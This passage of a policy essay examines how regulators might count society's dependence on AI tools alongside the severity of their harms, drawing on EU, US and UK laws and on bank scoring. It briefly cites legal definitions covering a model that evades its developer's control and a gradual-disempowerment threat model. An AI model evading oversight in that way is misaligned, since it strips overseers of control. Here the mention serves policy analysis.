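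Shutting down a model also cannot undo decisions people have already made with its help, and a vendor cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

### When institutions stop needing people

When the insurer dismissed its twelve readers, it began to depend more on its assistant and less on its staff. The readers could have disrupted the office by striking or resigning, so the managers had a reason to listen to them.

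*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something similar could happen to a whole society. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply because institutions need their work. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labor, and a government that relies on taxes from that labor has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated.

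Companies that keep people in charge may lose business to competitors that hand more decisions to AI. As AI takes over the work, people earn less, so they have less to spend and less to gain from a strike. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs. Governments that collect most of their taxes from AI profits have less reason to represent citizens. Even if AI never malfunctions or rebels, people may eventually no longer have enough money or influence to reverse the process, and in the worst case they cannot afford land, energy or food.

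Kulveit and colleagues add that some of this could begin before AI can do the work. If people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to teach them. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. The economy could grow quickly throughout, so people relying on the usual statistics might get little warning.

The weakest step in the argument is from losing economic importance to permanently losing political control. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote, and governments pay their pensions. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial test, because their governments need less tax from workers. Some of these governments largely ignore their citizens, but Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive this kind of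 change. The comparison is imperfect because Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals, army and civil service, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about a future in which AI could do nearly all such work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the theory for treating technology as the main force in history and people as bystanders. Jedlička argues that the theory includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, and that it describes a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight over it, so AI adoption might stall, reverse or take different paths in different countries.

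Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that people might notice the problem, but doubt that people could coordinate to stop it when economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another. The disagreement depends partly on timing, because strikes and boycotts work best while companies still need workers and customers. People would therefore have to resist before they lost most of their influence. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance and warns that the conflict could itself be very disruptive, but does not show that resistance would succeed.

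People may also organize to keep an AI system rather than limit it. The Journal reported that more than 20,000 people signed petitions in response to the retirement of GPT-4o. They were a small share of ChatGPT's users, but their protest suggests that public resistance will not always reduce dependence.

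## Which laws already count dependence, and which count only harm?

Regulators can decide which technology to supervise based on the harm it could do, or on how badly people would cope without it. Most AI laws use tests of harm. Tests of dependence come mainly from finance, where thousands of banks and insurers share the same few suppliers.

| Law | What brings a system or company under the rules | Does the number of users count? | Does difficulty of replacement count? |
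|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | As one factor among several | No |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Advanced capabilities, or a comparable impact | As one factor among several | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Computing power used in training, and the developer's revenue | No | No |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | The effect on finance if a technology supplier failed | Yes | Yes |
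| UK critical third parties regime | A threat to financial stability or confidence if a supplier failed | Yes | Yes, when regulators assess a supplier |

### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk by its use. High-risk uses include AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, and the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and detecting cheating in exams. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it falls in an area already on the list and its risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that of the uses already there.

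The insurer's assistant probably falls outside Annex III, which covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but does not mention summarizing medical reports for claims. The assistant would not count as high-risk even if losing it could prevent the insurer from processing most claims for sixty days. Even for systems on the list, the rules mostly concern accuracy, documentation and human oversight. In Shelby's terms, they address whether a system is fit to rely on more than whether the service can continue without it.

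The Commission must weigh eleven criteria when it judges the risk of a new use, and several sound like measures of dependence. They include how widely people use the system, how many people it could harm, whether a human can override it, and how easily someone can reverse its results. Another is how far people "are dependent on the outcome" because they cannot reasonably opt out.

The criterion about opting out covers the claimant's dependence on the insurer's decision, not the insurer's dependence on the assistant. The claimant would depend on that decision just as much if the insurer still employed its twelve readers. The Commission uses all eleven criteria only to judge whether the risk of harm is great enough, so wide use cannot bring a harmless system under the rules, though it can strengthen the case against a harmful one.

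These rules do not apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules will cover systems already on the market before those dates only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private company could therefore depend for years on an older tool that the rules never cover.

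The amendment comes closest to counting the loss of a tool in its rules on safety components, the parts of a product or system that protect people. A system used only for efficiency, automation or convenience does not normally qualify, but it does if its failure "would endanger health and safety". Suppose a water company buys an AI scheduler to save money on pump maintenance. If the scheduler stopped, nobody would be in danger as long as engineers could plan the work themselves, but the public might be if no engineer could. The company's fallback could therefore affect whether the scheduler qualifies. The amendment does not specify whether "failure" includes an outage at the vendor. Even if it does, a stoppage that only delayed insurance claims would not count.

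### Ten thousand business users

The EU AI Act has separate rules for foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, and the strictest apply to models with systemic risk. It defines this risk partly by a model's "reach" and by effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which would describe a fault in a model that ten insurers share. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

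Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it considers the model equivalent in capabilities or impact, based on seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five concern the model itself, including its size and training data, and two concern its users.

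Two of the criteria for systemic risk in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act concern how widely a model is used. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Commission presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The other is the number of registered end-users. Passing 10,000 business users does not automatically put a model in the systemic-risk category, because the Commission still has to consider the other criteria.

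The figure measures how many organizations use a model, not how much they depend on it. Ten thousand law firms that could stop using a model immediately count the same as 10,000 insurers that could not pay claims without it. A model that only 300 hospitals used would fall far below the figure, even if none of them could admit patients without it.

Hacker and colleagues warn that a test based on computing power may miss smaller systems built deep into critical infrastructure, while covering large models that society hardly relies on. They think the EU's Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology is.

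A computing threshold does have a practical advantage. Before a developer sells a model, it knows how much computing power it used, while regulators can measure dependence only after organizations have adopted the model.

### "A single incident" in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Most of the duties, including publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

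The text of the California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
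- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition.

Suppose a shared model stops working at 10,000 firms and costs each of them $150,000. The $1.5 billion total comes from one incident, so it fits the words "single incident", but the list of three things would exclude it because a model that merely stops has not attacked anyone or evaded control. The firms' lost work also might not count as a loss of property.

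Errors that build up slowly fit the definition even less well. If an update makes a model omit more footnotes from medical reports, insurers across the country could decide claims wrongly for a year. Their combined losses might exceed $1 billion without any event that a court would easily recognize as a single incident.

Dependence can still affect whether an AI cyberattack reaches the thresholds. An attack on a hospital chain's records might seriously injure 20 patients if staff could work on paper and 80 if they could not, and only the second case would exceed the threshold of 50.

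California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. New York requires a report within 72 hours under a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate. Neither state's definition of such an incident includes an ordinary outage.

The omission looks deliberate. California's legislature named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as its concerns, which all come from what a model can do rather than from who relies on it. Every year, the state's Department of Technology must advise on whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers, but not its definition of catastrophic risk.

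### How the EU picks out critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial institutions since January 2025. It leads to the supervision of their suppliers in three steps:

1. Institutions keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and report it to their supervisors.
2. European authorities use the registers to assess what would happen to the financial system if each supplier failed. They consider how important its customers are, how much those customers rely on it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace.
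3. The authorities designate the suppliers they judge critical, and one authority takes the lead in overseeing each of them.

The criteria cover reliance, ubiquity, criticality and substitutability, which is most of what a regulator would need to know about dependence. They do not include whether a bank's own staff could continue the work by hand.

In November 2025 the EU named 19 suppliers that regulators can examine to see whether they manage their risks well enough to keep their services running. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services (Muvija M and Young, 2026, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list.

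### Britain's critical third parties

Britain created a similar system in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure might "threaten the stability of, or confidence in" the financial system, according to The Regulatory Review's *U.K. Moves to Tighten Regulation of Financial Sector* (2025). The supplier does not have to be a technology company.

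The financial regulators usually recommend a supplier, and the Treasury consults that supplier before deciding. In *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, Morrison Foerster expects future choices to depend on how much firms rely on a supplier, how important the services it supports are, whether substitutes exist, and what a disruption would do. From March 18, 2027, many financial firms will have to submit a register of their important suppliers every year, which should make these judgments easier.

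The regulators' detailed rules took effect on January 1, 2025, but applied to nobody for more than 18 months. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first four designations, which took effect on July 13, 2026, and cover the British or European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on November 17. The government expects the list to stay short, although the law sets no limit.

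A designated supplier must identify and manage the risks to its critical services. It must also keep regulators and customers informed, especially during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Other rules cover the supplier's supply chain, cybersecurity and changes to its systems. Regulators can also demand reports based on information from inside the company, according to Claims Journal (2024). If OpenAI were designated, the supply chain rules would be relevant to failures like that of July 23, 2026, when an infrastructure provider's routine maintenance disrupted OpenAI's services.

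The regulators oversee only the services whose failure could affect the whole system, and designation is not a license. Banks and insurers remain responsible for their own fallbacks.

Regulators can publicly censure a supplier that breaks the rules, set conditions on its services or ban it from serving financial firms. But a ban would be very hard to use because it would cause the disruption regulators want to prevent.

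The regulators have not decided how to charge for this oversight and are taking comments until January 19, 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). When they consulted on the rules themselves, suppliers wanted to limit compliance costs, while financial firms wanted suppliers to be more accountable and share more information.

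### The call to designate AI companies

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinize the Treasury and the financial regulators, published a report on AI in finance. The report described British financial firms as "overly reliant" on a small number of US technology companies for AI and cloud services, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and it wanted regulators to run AI-specific stress tests.

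In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden said the Treasury could designate an AI provider if the failure of its services would threaten financial stability. But the evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI in a way that posed a systemic risk. Breeden expected that risk to increase, potentially rapidly.

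In its reply, the Treasury committed only to making its first designation decisions during 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Computer Weekly reported that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was "perplexed at the apparent inertia".

The Treasury has since designated nine companies, but none for its AI models. According to Lewis Silkin, the committee welcomed the first four designations and said the government might need to add specific AI companies as financial firms use more AI.

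The current list may cover some AI services indirectly, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their cloud businesses. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud depends partly on a company that regulators already oversee. But Anthropic itself has no duties under the regime, and the official announcements of the first four designations do not mention AI.

A new survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority suggests that financial firms depend more on outside AI suppliers than they did in 2024. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material in 2026 used outside suppliers' AI, up from 35% two years earlier. The number of highly material systems also rose, although they fell from 16% to about 7% of all reported AI systems.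 These figures imply that the number of highly material systems using outside suppliers' AI grew by more than half.

Only 24% of responding firms reported deep knowledge of outside suppliers' AI systems, while 77% reported it for systems they had developed themselves. Dependence on critical suppliers was a high or severe concern for 40%, and 63% expected it to be one within three years.

The survey makes Breeden's view of the current risk harder to defend than it was in April. But it does not show that the failure of any particular AI company would threaten the financial system, which the Treasury has to establish.

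### Extending the approach beyond finance

Hospitals, power companies and local governments use many of the same suppliers as financial firms, but British financial regulators oversee only what a supplier does for finance. The reasons for supervising suppliers also apply outside finance. Hospitals, too, share suppliers without knowing it, and an outage can harm their patients' health.

Some of the benefits may reach other sectors without new laws. If Amazon makes a data center more reliable to satisfy financial regulators, hospitals that use the same data center gain too. But those regulators would have little reason to examine a service that only hospitals use.

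In October 2026 the British government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could give it powers over AI developers outside finance. If an energy company or a data center used an AI model, the model and its developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems and penalize it for not complying.

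Smith objects that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion and that it came too late for Parliament to have much chance to examine it. Smith also argues that regulation already delays British access to the best models, which matters because Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own. Smith cites research that found developers had delayed or withheld, relative to the United States, 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

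Those figures show that delays happen, but they don't measure how many more this amendment would cause. Britain's lack of its own developer also supports the other side, because a country that relies on foreign models has good reason to find out what would happen if it lost them.

Finance is also better prepared for this kind of supervision than most sectors. Its regulators already collect detailed records from banks and have a clear goal: to keep the financial system stable. Law firms, by contrast, do not form a system that an outage could bring down. If ten sectors each had their own regime, one cloud company might have to answer the same questions ten times. Britain and the EU have already needed an agreement to coordinate their regimes, and a Bloomberg director responded to its designation by calling for "a coherent global approach".

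Supervision could also increase concentration. Only the largest suppliers have to pay for it, which should help their smaller competitors, but customers may see designation as a sign of quality and choose those suppliers more often. Customers may also put less effort into their own fallbacks if they think a regulator is keeping the supplier safe.

It is too early to tell whether these regimes prevent outages, since British regulators began overseeing suppliers only in July 2026. The case for extending them is stronger for hospitals and electricity networks, which need one another in an emergency, than for offices that can wait for service to return. Governments could start in those two sectors by collecting registers of suppliers, as financial regulators do. This would cost much less than supervising the suppliers and show how many organizations share them.

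## How could regulators weigh dependence alongside severity?

To measure dependence, a regulator needs facts about a tool's customers, such as how long they would need to replace it. Testing the tool cannot provide these facts. Financial regulators have done the most to decide which of them to collect.

### What to measure

The Financial Stability Board's 2025 report suggests indicators that national authorities could use.

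| What regulators want to know | Possible indicators | Where the data could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | The number of critical AI uses that rely on outside suppliers; a register of critical AI services | Surveys of financial firms, and the plans firms already keep for surviving a crisis |
| Concentration | The number of critical services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected suppliers; suppliers' market shares | Registers from many firms, combined, and what suppliers disclose about their own suppliers |
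| Substitutability | The cost and time of switching; the number of competing suppliers; the price and performance of widely used services | Firms' estimates, suppliers' websites and public rankings of models |
| Systemic importance | The number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use outside AI, and their share of the sector's assets | Firms' registers, matched with financial data that regulators already hold |

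Regulators collect little of this data so far. The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organization. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. Most reporting was voluntary, so the firms that answered may differ from those that did not.

Firms also differ in how they classify models they buy and adapt, with some reporting them as third-party models and others as their own. If two banks each adapt ten purchased models, one could report ten outside dependencies and the other none. Firms also mostly rate the criticality of their tools themselves, and they have little reason to rate a tool as critical if that brings closer supervision.

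Substitutability is the least developed part. A public ranking can show that two models perform equally well, but not that an insurer using one would need two months to connect the other to its claims database. The Board's indicators also cover only switches from one AI service to another, so an insurer that kept its twelve readers could report the same switching time and number of competing suppliers as one that dismissed them.

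Because of these gaps, a score could make a sector look safer than it is. Regulators can improve the data with a short questionnaire. Some authorities in the Board's survey recommended asking only a few valuable questions, and one credited simple questions for its very high response rate. A regulator could start by asking organizations how long they can work without the tool, what they would use instead, and when they last tried that alternative.

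The regulator could then check some of the answers. Suppose it picks 50 of 1,000 firms at random, has each switch off its main AI tool for a day, and finds that the fallback fails at 20 of them. It could make a rough but useful estimate that about 40% of the fallbacks in the sector would fail, give or take 14 percentage points.

### Shelby's matrix

Shelby proposes a way to sort a firm's AI tools that does take manual work into account. The firm first rates each tool's criticality to an important service as high or low, then puts the tool into one of three classes. A tool is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable time and effort. It is "degradable" if the firm could fall back on a reduced service, such as manual work or fixed rules, without intolerable disruption. It is "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback.

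Together, the two ratings give four tiers.

| Tier | Criticality | Fallback | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Inform the board, get assurances from the supplier, plan an exit and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | High | Another supplier or a reduced service | Practice using the fallback, and set limits on the disruption it may cause |
| 3 | Low | None | Watch for the tool spreading into critical work |
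| 4 | Low | Easy to replace | Apply ordinary monitoring |

The insurer's assistant belongs in Tier 1 and the law firm's in Tier 4. The planning department's assistant belongs in Tier 2 if the department considers sorting letters critical and its planners can still do the sorting.

Under Shelby's rule for such cases, a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". If the planners try the old checklist for a day and cannot cope, the assistant moves to Tier 1, even though the assistant itself has not changed.

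Shelby also wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a tool can become before they treat it as having failed. An insurer that runs 500 old medical reports through its assistant every night might set the limit at ten summaries that omit something important. If there were more than ten, the insurer would switch to its fallback, as it would if the assistant had stopped working.

The matrix is simple enough for a small firm to use, but a replacement that takes two days and one that takes two months might both count as "acceptable". Shelby suggests that a numerical score for the time and effort of switching could improve it. A firm filling in the matrix also cannot see that nine competitors plan to hire the same temporary staff, so a regulator would have to combine the results from many firms. Nobody seems to have tested whether firms that use the matrix recover faster.

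The matrix also leaves out severity. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of people could end up in Tier 4 if the employer can easily replace it.

### How regulators score banks

For more than a decade, bank regulators have scored how much damage an institution's failure would do. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, scores the world's largest banks every year. Banks that score above a cutoff are "global systemically important banks" and must hold extra capital, mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The 2025 list had 29 banks, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*.

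The Basel Committee's standard, *Global systemically important banks*, measures the impact of a bank's failure "rather than the likelihood that a failure could occur", so even a cautious, well-run bank can score very high. Regulators could similarly assess what would happen to an AI vendor's customers if the vendor stopped operating, without first having to judge how reliable it is.

A bank's score is based on its share of the activity of all the banks in the sample, which includes the 75 largest. Before a cap described below, the formula is

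score = 10,000 × Σ *w*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ / *B*ᵢ)

where *b*ᵢ is the bank's amount of one kind of activity, *B*ᵢ is the total for the sample, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that activity. A bank with 3% of every activity would score 300. The weights fall into five categories, each worth 20%.

| Category | Indicators and weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Activity across borders | Claims (10%) and liabilities (10%) |
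| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system, liabilities within it, and securities outstanding (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | Payments and assets held in custody for clients (6.67% each); underwriting and trading volume (3.33% each) |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or available for sale (6.67% each) |

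The 2019 version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, which did not yet include trading volume, works through the score of an invented bank. The bank scores 250 for size, 208.3 for interconnectedness, 391.7 for complexity and 62.5 for cross-border activity. Its substitutability score would be 836.7, mainly because it holds a fifth of all assets in custody, but the Committee caps that category at 500. The five scores average 282.5, which rounds to 283.

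The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* sets the cutoff at a score of 130. Above that, the extra capital rises in steps of 100 points, from 1% to 3.5% of the bank's assets, weighted for risk. The invented bank scores 283, so it must hold an extra 1.5%. Without the cap, it would score 350 and need 2%.

The Committee introduced the cap because substitutability was affecting the scores of banks that dominate payments and custody more than intended. Copying the cap for AI vendors would be a mistake because it would limit the scores of the vendors whose customers have the fewest alternatives.

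#### What the bank score would miss

Scores also depend on what regulators choose to count. Poon and Lozano (2022) reported that when the Committee added trading volume to the scoring, six of the seven Asian banks on the list got lower scores, even though Asian banks were growing. One moved down a step and needed less extra capital. The lower scores did not necessarily mean that customers could replace these banks more easily.

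A more serious problem for AI is that the formula measures shares of a total. The total exposures of the banks in the sample rose from about €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, but a bank that grew at the same pace would have kept the same size score. Similarly, if every insurer relied twice as heavily on AI, each vendor's share would stay the same. A regulator would also need an absolute measure, such as the number of insurers that could not process most claims for a week without a particular vendor.

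The bank rules offer a useful way to handle supervisors' judgment. Supervisors can override a bank's score only in exceptional cases, with documented evidence about the impact of its failure. A home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower a bank's capital requirement than to raise it. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a country to protect its own vendors.

#### Should a popular vendor pay for its success?

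The steps in the bank rules deliberately discourage banks from becoming more systemically important. If a bank with €1 trillion in risk-weighted assets moves from the first step to the second, it must hold another €5 billion in capital. An AI vendor could reasonably complain that a similar rule would punish it for making something people want to use.

A regulator can avoid much of this by letting vendors lower their scores without losing customers. A vendor could promise six months' notice before withdrawing a model, let customers export their records and instructions in a format other products can read, or arrange for a second cloud company to host the model. If these steps cut an insurer's switching time from sixty days to five, the vendor's dependence score should fall, even if its market share rises.

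Vendors would still be penalized somewhat for gaining customers, because they would take on more duties. That seems fair when the duties are light compared with the losses they could prevent. It would be harder to justify imposing the same requirements on a small vendor as soon as one hospital adopted its product.

### Four tools and three rankings

In an invented example, a regulator scores four tools from 1 to 5 for severity and for dependence. An AI note-taker's mistakes do little harm, but the offices that use it have stopped taking their own notes. A coding assistant is similar, though its mistakes do slightly more harm. A hiring screen can unfairly deny people jobs, and employers would struggle somewhat without it. A medical triage tool, which decides which patients to see first, can kill someone by making a mistake, but the hospitals using it have kept nurses who can take over.

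| Tool | Severity | Dependence | Sum | Product | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taker | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Coding assistant | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Hiring screen | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| Medical triage tool | 5 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 5 |

If the regulator adds the scores, the note-taker comes last and the others tie. If it multiplies them, the hiring screen comes first. If it uses only each system's higher score, the hiring screen comes last and the others tie. The regulator could therefore move the hiring screen from first to last just by changing how it combines the scores.

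Each method involves a value judgment. Adding the scores makes one point of dependence count as much as one point of severity. Multiplying them gives priority to tools with similar scores on both scales, which is why the hiring screen ranks so high. Using only the higher score makes a tool that scores 5 on both scales no more urgent than the note-taker.

#### Counting the same harm twice

A combined score can also count one loss twice. An official might give the triage tool a 5 for severity partly because an outage would delay treatment, then add points for dependence because of the same outage.

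Clear definitions prevent most double counting. The severity score should cover the harm from wrong answers while the tool is running, and the dependence score should cover the harm from having to work without it. If a bad update affects ten insurers, each wrong summary counts toward severity, and the delay after the insurers switch off the assistant counts toward dependence.

#### Averages can hide the most dependent customers

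A dependence score for a tool also has to summarize many customers. If 900 of them would score 1 and the other 100 would score 5, the average is 1.4, so losing the tool looks harmless. A regulator would learn more from the number of customers who score 4 or 5, particularly if they all do the same kind of work.

### The trouble with multiplying ranks

Scores from 1 to 5 are ranks. They show that a 5 is worse than a 4, but not how much worse. Suppose the regulator changes the worst score on each scale from 5 to 10 and leaves the other scores alone. The coding assistant and the triage tool now have products of 20. The hiring screen still has 12 and drops from first place to third, even though no tool has moved up or down on either scale.

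*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes several related faults in multiplying scores for severity, occurrence and detection. One is that the 1,000 possible combinations of three scores produce only 120 different results. The insurer's score of 120 for an omitted footnote, for example, could have come from 24 different combinations, some with much higher severity scores.

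Raising the severity score by one point can also change the product by very different amounts, depending on the other two scores. If a failure scores 3 for severity and 8 for both occurrence and detection, the product is 192, and raising severity by one point adds 64. If it scores 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, the product is again 192, but raising severity by one point adds only 24.

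Shebl and colleagues also compared the scores with real events. Two hospital teams had used the method to list and score what could go wrong with two antibiotics. The researchers found 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' reports from the previous three years. How often the teams expected a failure had little relationship to how often staff reported it. The most commonly reported problem was missed doses, which neither team had listed. The sample is small, and hospital staff do not report every incident. Still, a missed dose is a little like an outage, and both teams overlooked it, thinking mainly of ways the drug could be given wrongly.

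Many organizations use a simpler chart called a risk matrix, which assigns a priority to each combination of frequency and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little research had rigorously tested whether these charts improve decisions. Risk matrices can be especially misleading when the more severe events are less frequent. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu describe a published warning that a matrix could do worse than choosing at random in such cases, but they also think matrices can help people discuss which risks are high.

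Suppose a chart labels any probability above 50% and any loss above $500,000 as "high". One tool has a 40% chance of causing a $400,000 loss, so it is low on both scales. Another has a 60% chance of causing a $150,000 loss, so it is high on probability and gets the higher priority. But its expected loss is $90,000, compared with $160,000 for the first tool.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing these matrices with measured quantities and probability distributions, which would also help regulators weigh dependence alongside severity. Multiplying a probability by a loss gives an expected loss, but severity and dependence both describe harm, so their product has no such meaning. If an AI note-taker's mistakes cost $10,000 a year and its outages cost $500,000, the two can be added to give a total of $510,000 a year.

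Regulators should use real amounts where they have them. For most AI tools they don't, and a precise-looking dollar figure based on guesses could be as misleading as a rank. Even with good figures, regulators would still have to decide how many delayed insurance claims are as bad as one unfair rejection for a job.

### Separate scores, separate duties

A regulator can avoid most of these problems by keeping the two scores separate, so that it doesn't have to decide whether an unfair hiring screen is worse than an irreplaceable note-taker. For example, a score of 4 or 5 on either scale could trigger duties that address that kind of harm. The note-taker and the coding assistant would then need fallbacks, while the hiring screen and the triage tool would need more testing and human review. A tool that scored 5 on both scales would need all of these measures.

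A cutoff can impose different duties on similar tools, because a tool that scores 3 may differ little from one that scores 4. Lighter duties for middling scores would reduce the difference. The hiring screen's users, for example, might have to write down how they would screen applicants without it, but not rehearse that plan every year.

#### Reducing the harm from mistakes

Testing and human review are the main remedies for severity. An employer could test a hiring screen on past applications before using it and again after every update, then have a person check a sample of rejections. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft toolkit from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), recommends both, in proportion to how important and risky each use is.

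Firms can also limit what an AI tool does without human approval. In October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) called on financial firms to set clear triggers for when AI agents need a person's approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). For example, an insurer might let an agent pay claims of up to $1,000 but require a person to approve larger ones.

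Reviewers who still do some of the work without the AI can also help during an outage.

#### Reducing the harm from losing a tool

To manage dependence, an organization needs a tested fallback and an exit plan for leaving a vendor permanently. The plan should list the records to export, the replacement product and the people who would make the switch. The organization can test the plan by moving a small share of the work to the replacement and timing it. If the insurer takes three weeks to move a tenth of its claims, its plan to switch completely in two weeks is probably wrong.

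Vendors have to help, because customers cannot discover some of the risks themselves. A vendor could tell customers which model, cloud company and data centers its product relies on, and warn them before any of these changes. If publishing the details would help attackers or competitors, the vendor could give them to the regulator instead. The regulator could then tell an insurer, for example, that its two vendors share a supplier, without naming the supplier.

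Industry groups worry about the burden. GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, generally supports the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) draft practices but does not want them to become prescriptive rules. It also wants firms to be able to use their existing risk procedures. Shelby similarly recommends that firms add AI to their existing registers of important services instead of creating new ones. This should save work, but the registers must identify the AI, because the FSB found that AI problems can be hard to pick out of general records of suppliers and incidents.

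#### Would this distract from catastrophic risks?

Regulators have limited staff, so time spent on AI note-takers leaves less for models that might help someone build a biological weapon. Adding severity and dependence into a single score would make this worse, because a tool that scores 5 for severity and 1 for dependence would rank below one that scores 3 and 4. If each had its own duties, a dangerous model would still have to be tested even if its dependence score were low.

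But separate duties do not create more inspectors, so a regulator may also need separate budgets. A five-point scale is too crude for catastrophes, since a tool that could kill five people and one that could kill five million might both score 5. Laws aimed at the most advanced models, such as California's, should keep their own thresholds and staff.

The FSB has addressed the two problems separately. When it published its draft practices in June 2026, it said it had not developed them to address recent risks from the most advanced ("frontier") models, although some of the practices would help (FSB, 2026). In August its chair, Bailey (2026), warned about the risks of frontier AI in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. One organization can evidently pay attention to both problems, but this does not show that either gets enough attention.

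The two efforts can also support each other. A government that finds a dangerous flaw in a model can withdraw the model sooner if hospitals have practiced working without it.

### Incident reports that measure recovery

Many of the data problems would shrink if vendors and customers reported outages in a consistent way. The Financial Stability Board already has a common format for operational and cyber incidents, called FIRE, which can include incidents related to AI. For dependence, a report would need to cover at least:

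- how many organizations and people the incident affected, and what work stopped
- when the service failed, when it returned and when customers cleared their backlogs
- which supplier caused the failure
- whether customers tried a fallback, and how much of the work it handled.

Regulators who look only at the number of users can misjudge an outage. Suppose one outage stops 10,000 offices for an hour and another stops 200 insurers for five days. The first affects fifty times as many organizations, but it causes 10,000 organization-hours of downtime, compared with 24,000 for the second. The insurers would also need much longer to catch up.

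Customers have to report the recovery time because the vendor cannot see it. After the insurer's one-day outage, the vendor's status page would show the service as restored ten days before the insurer cleared its backlog.

Regulators would need slightly different information about a bad update, including the date of the change and how many decisions customers had to review. Many bad updates would still go unnoticed.

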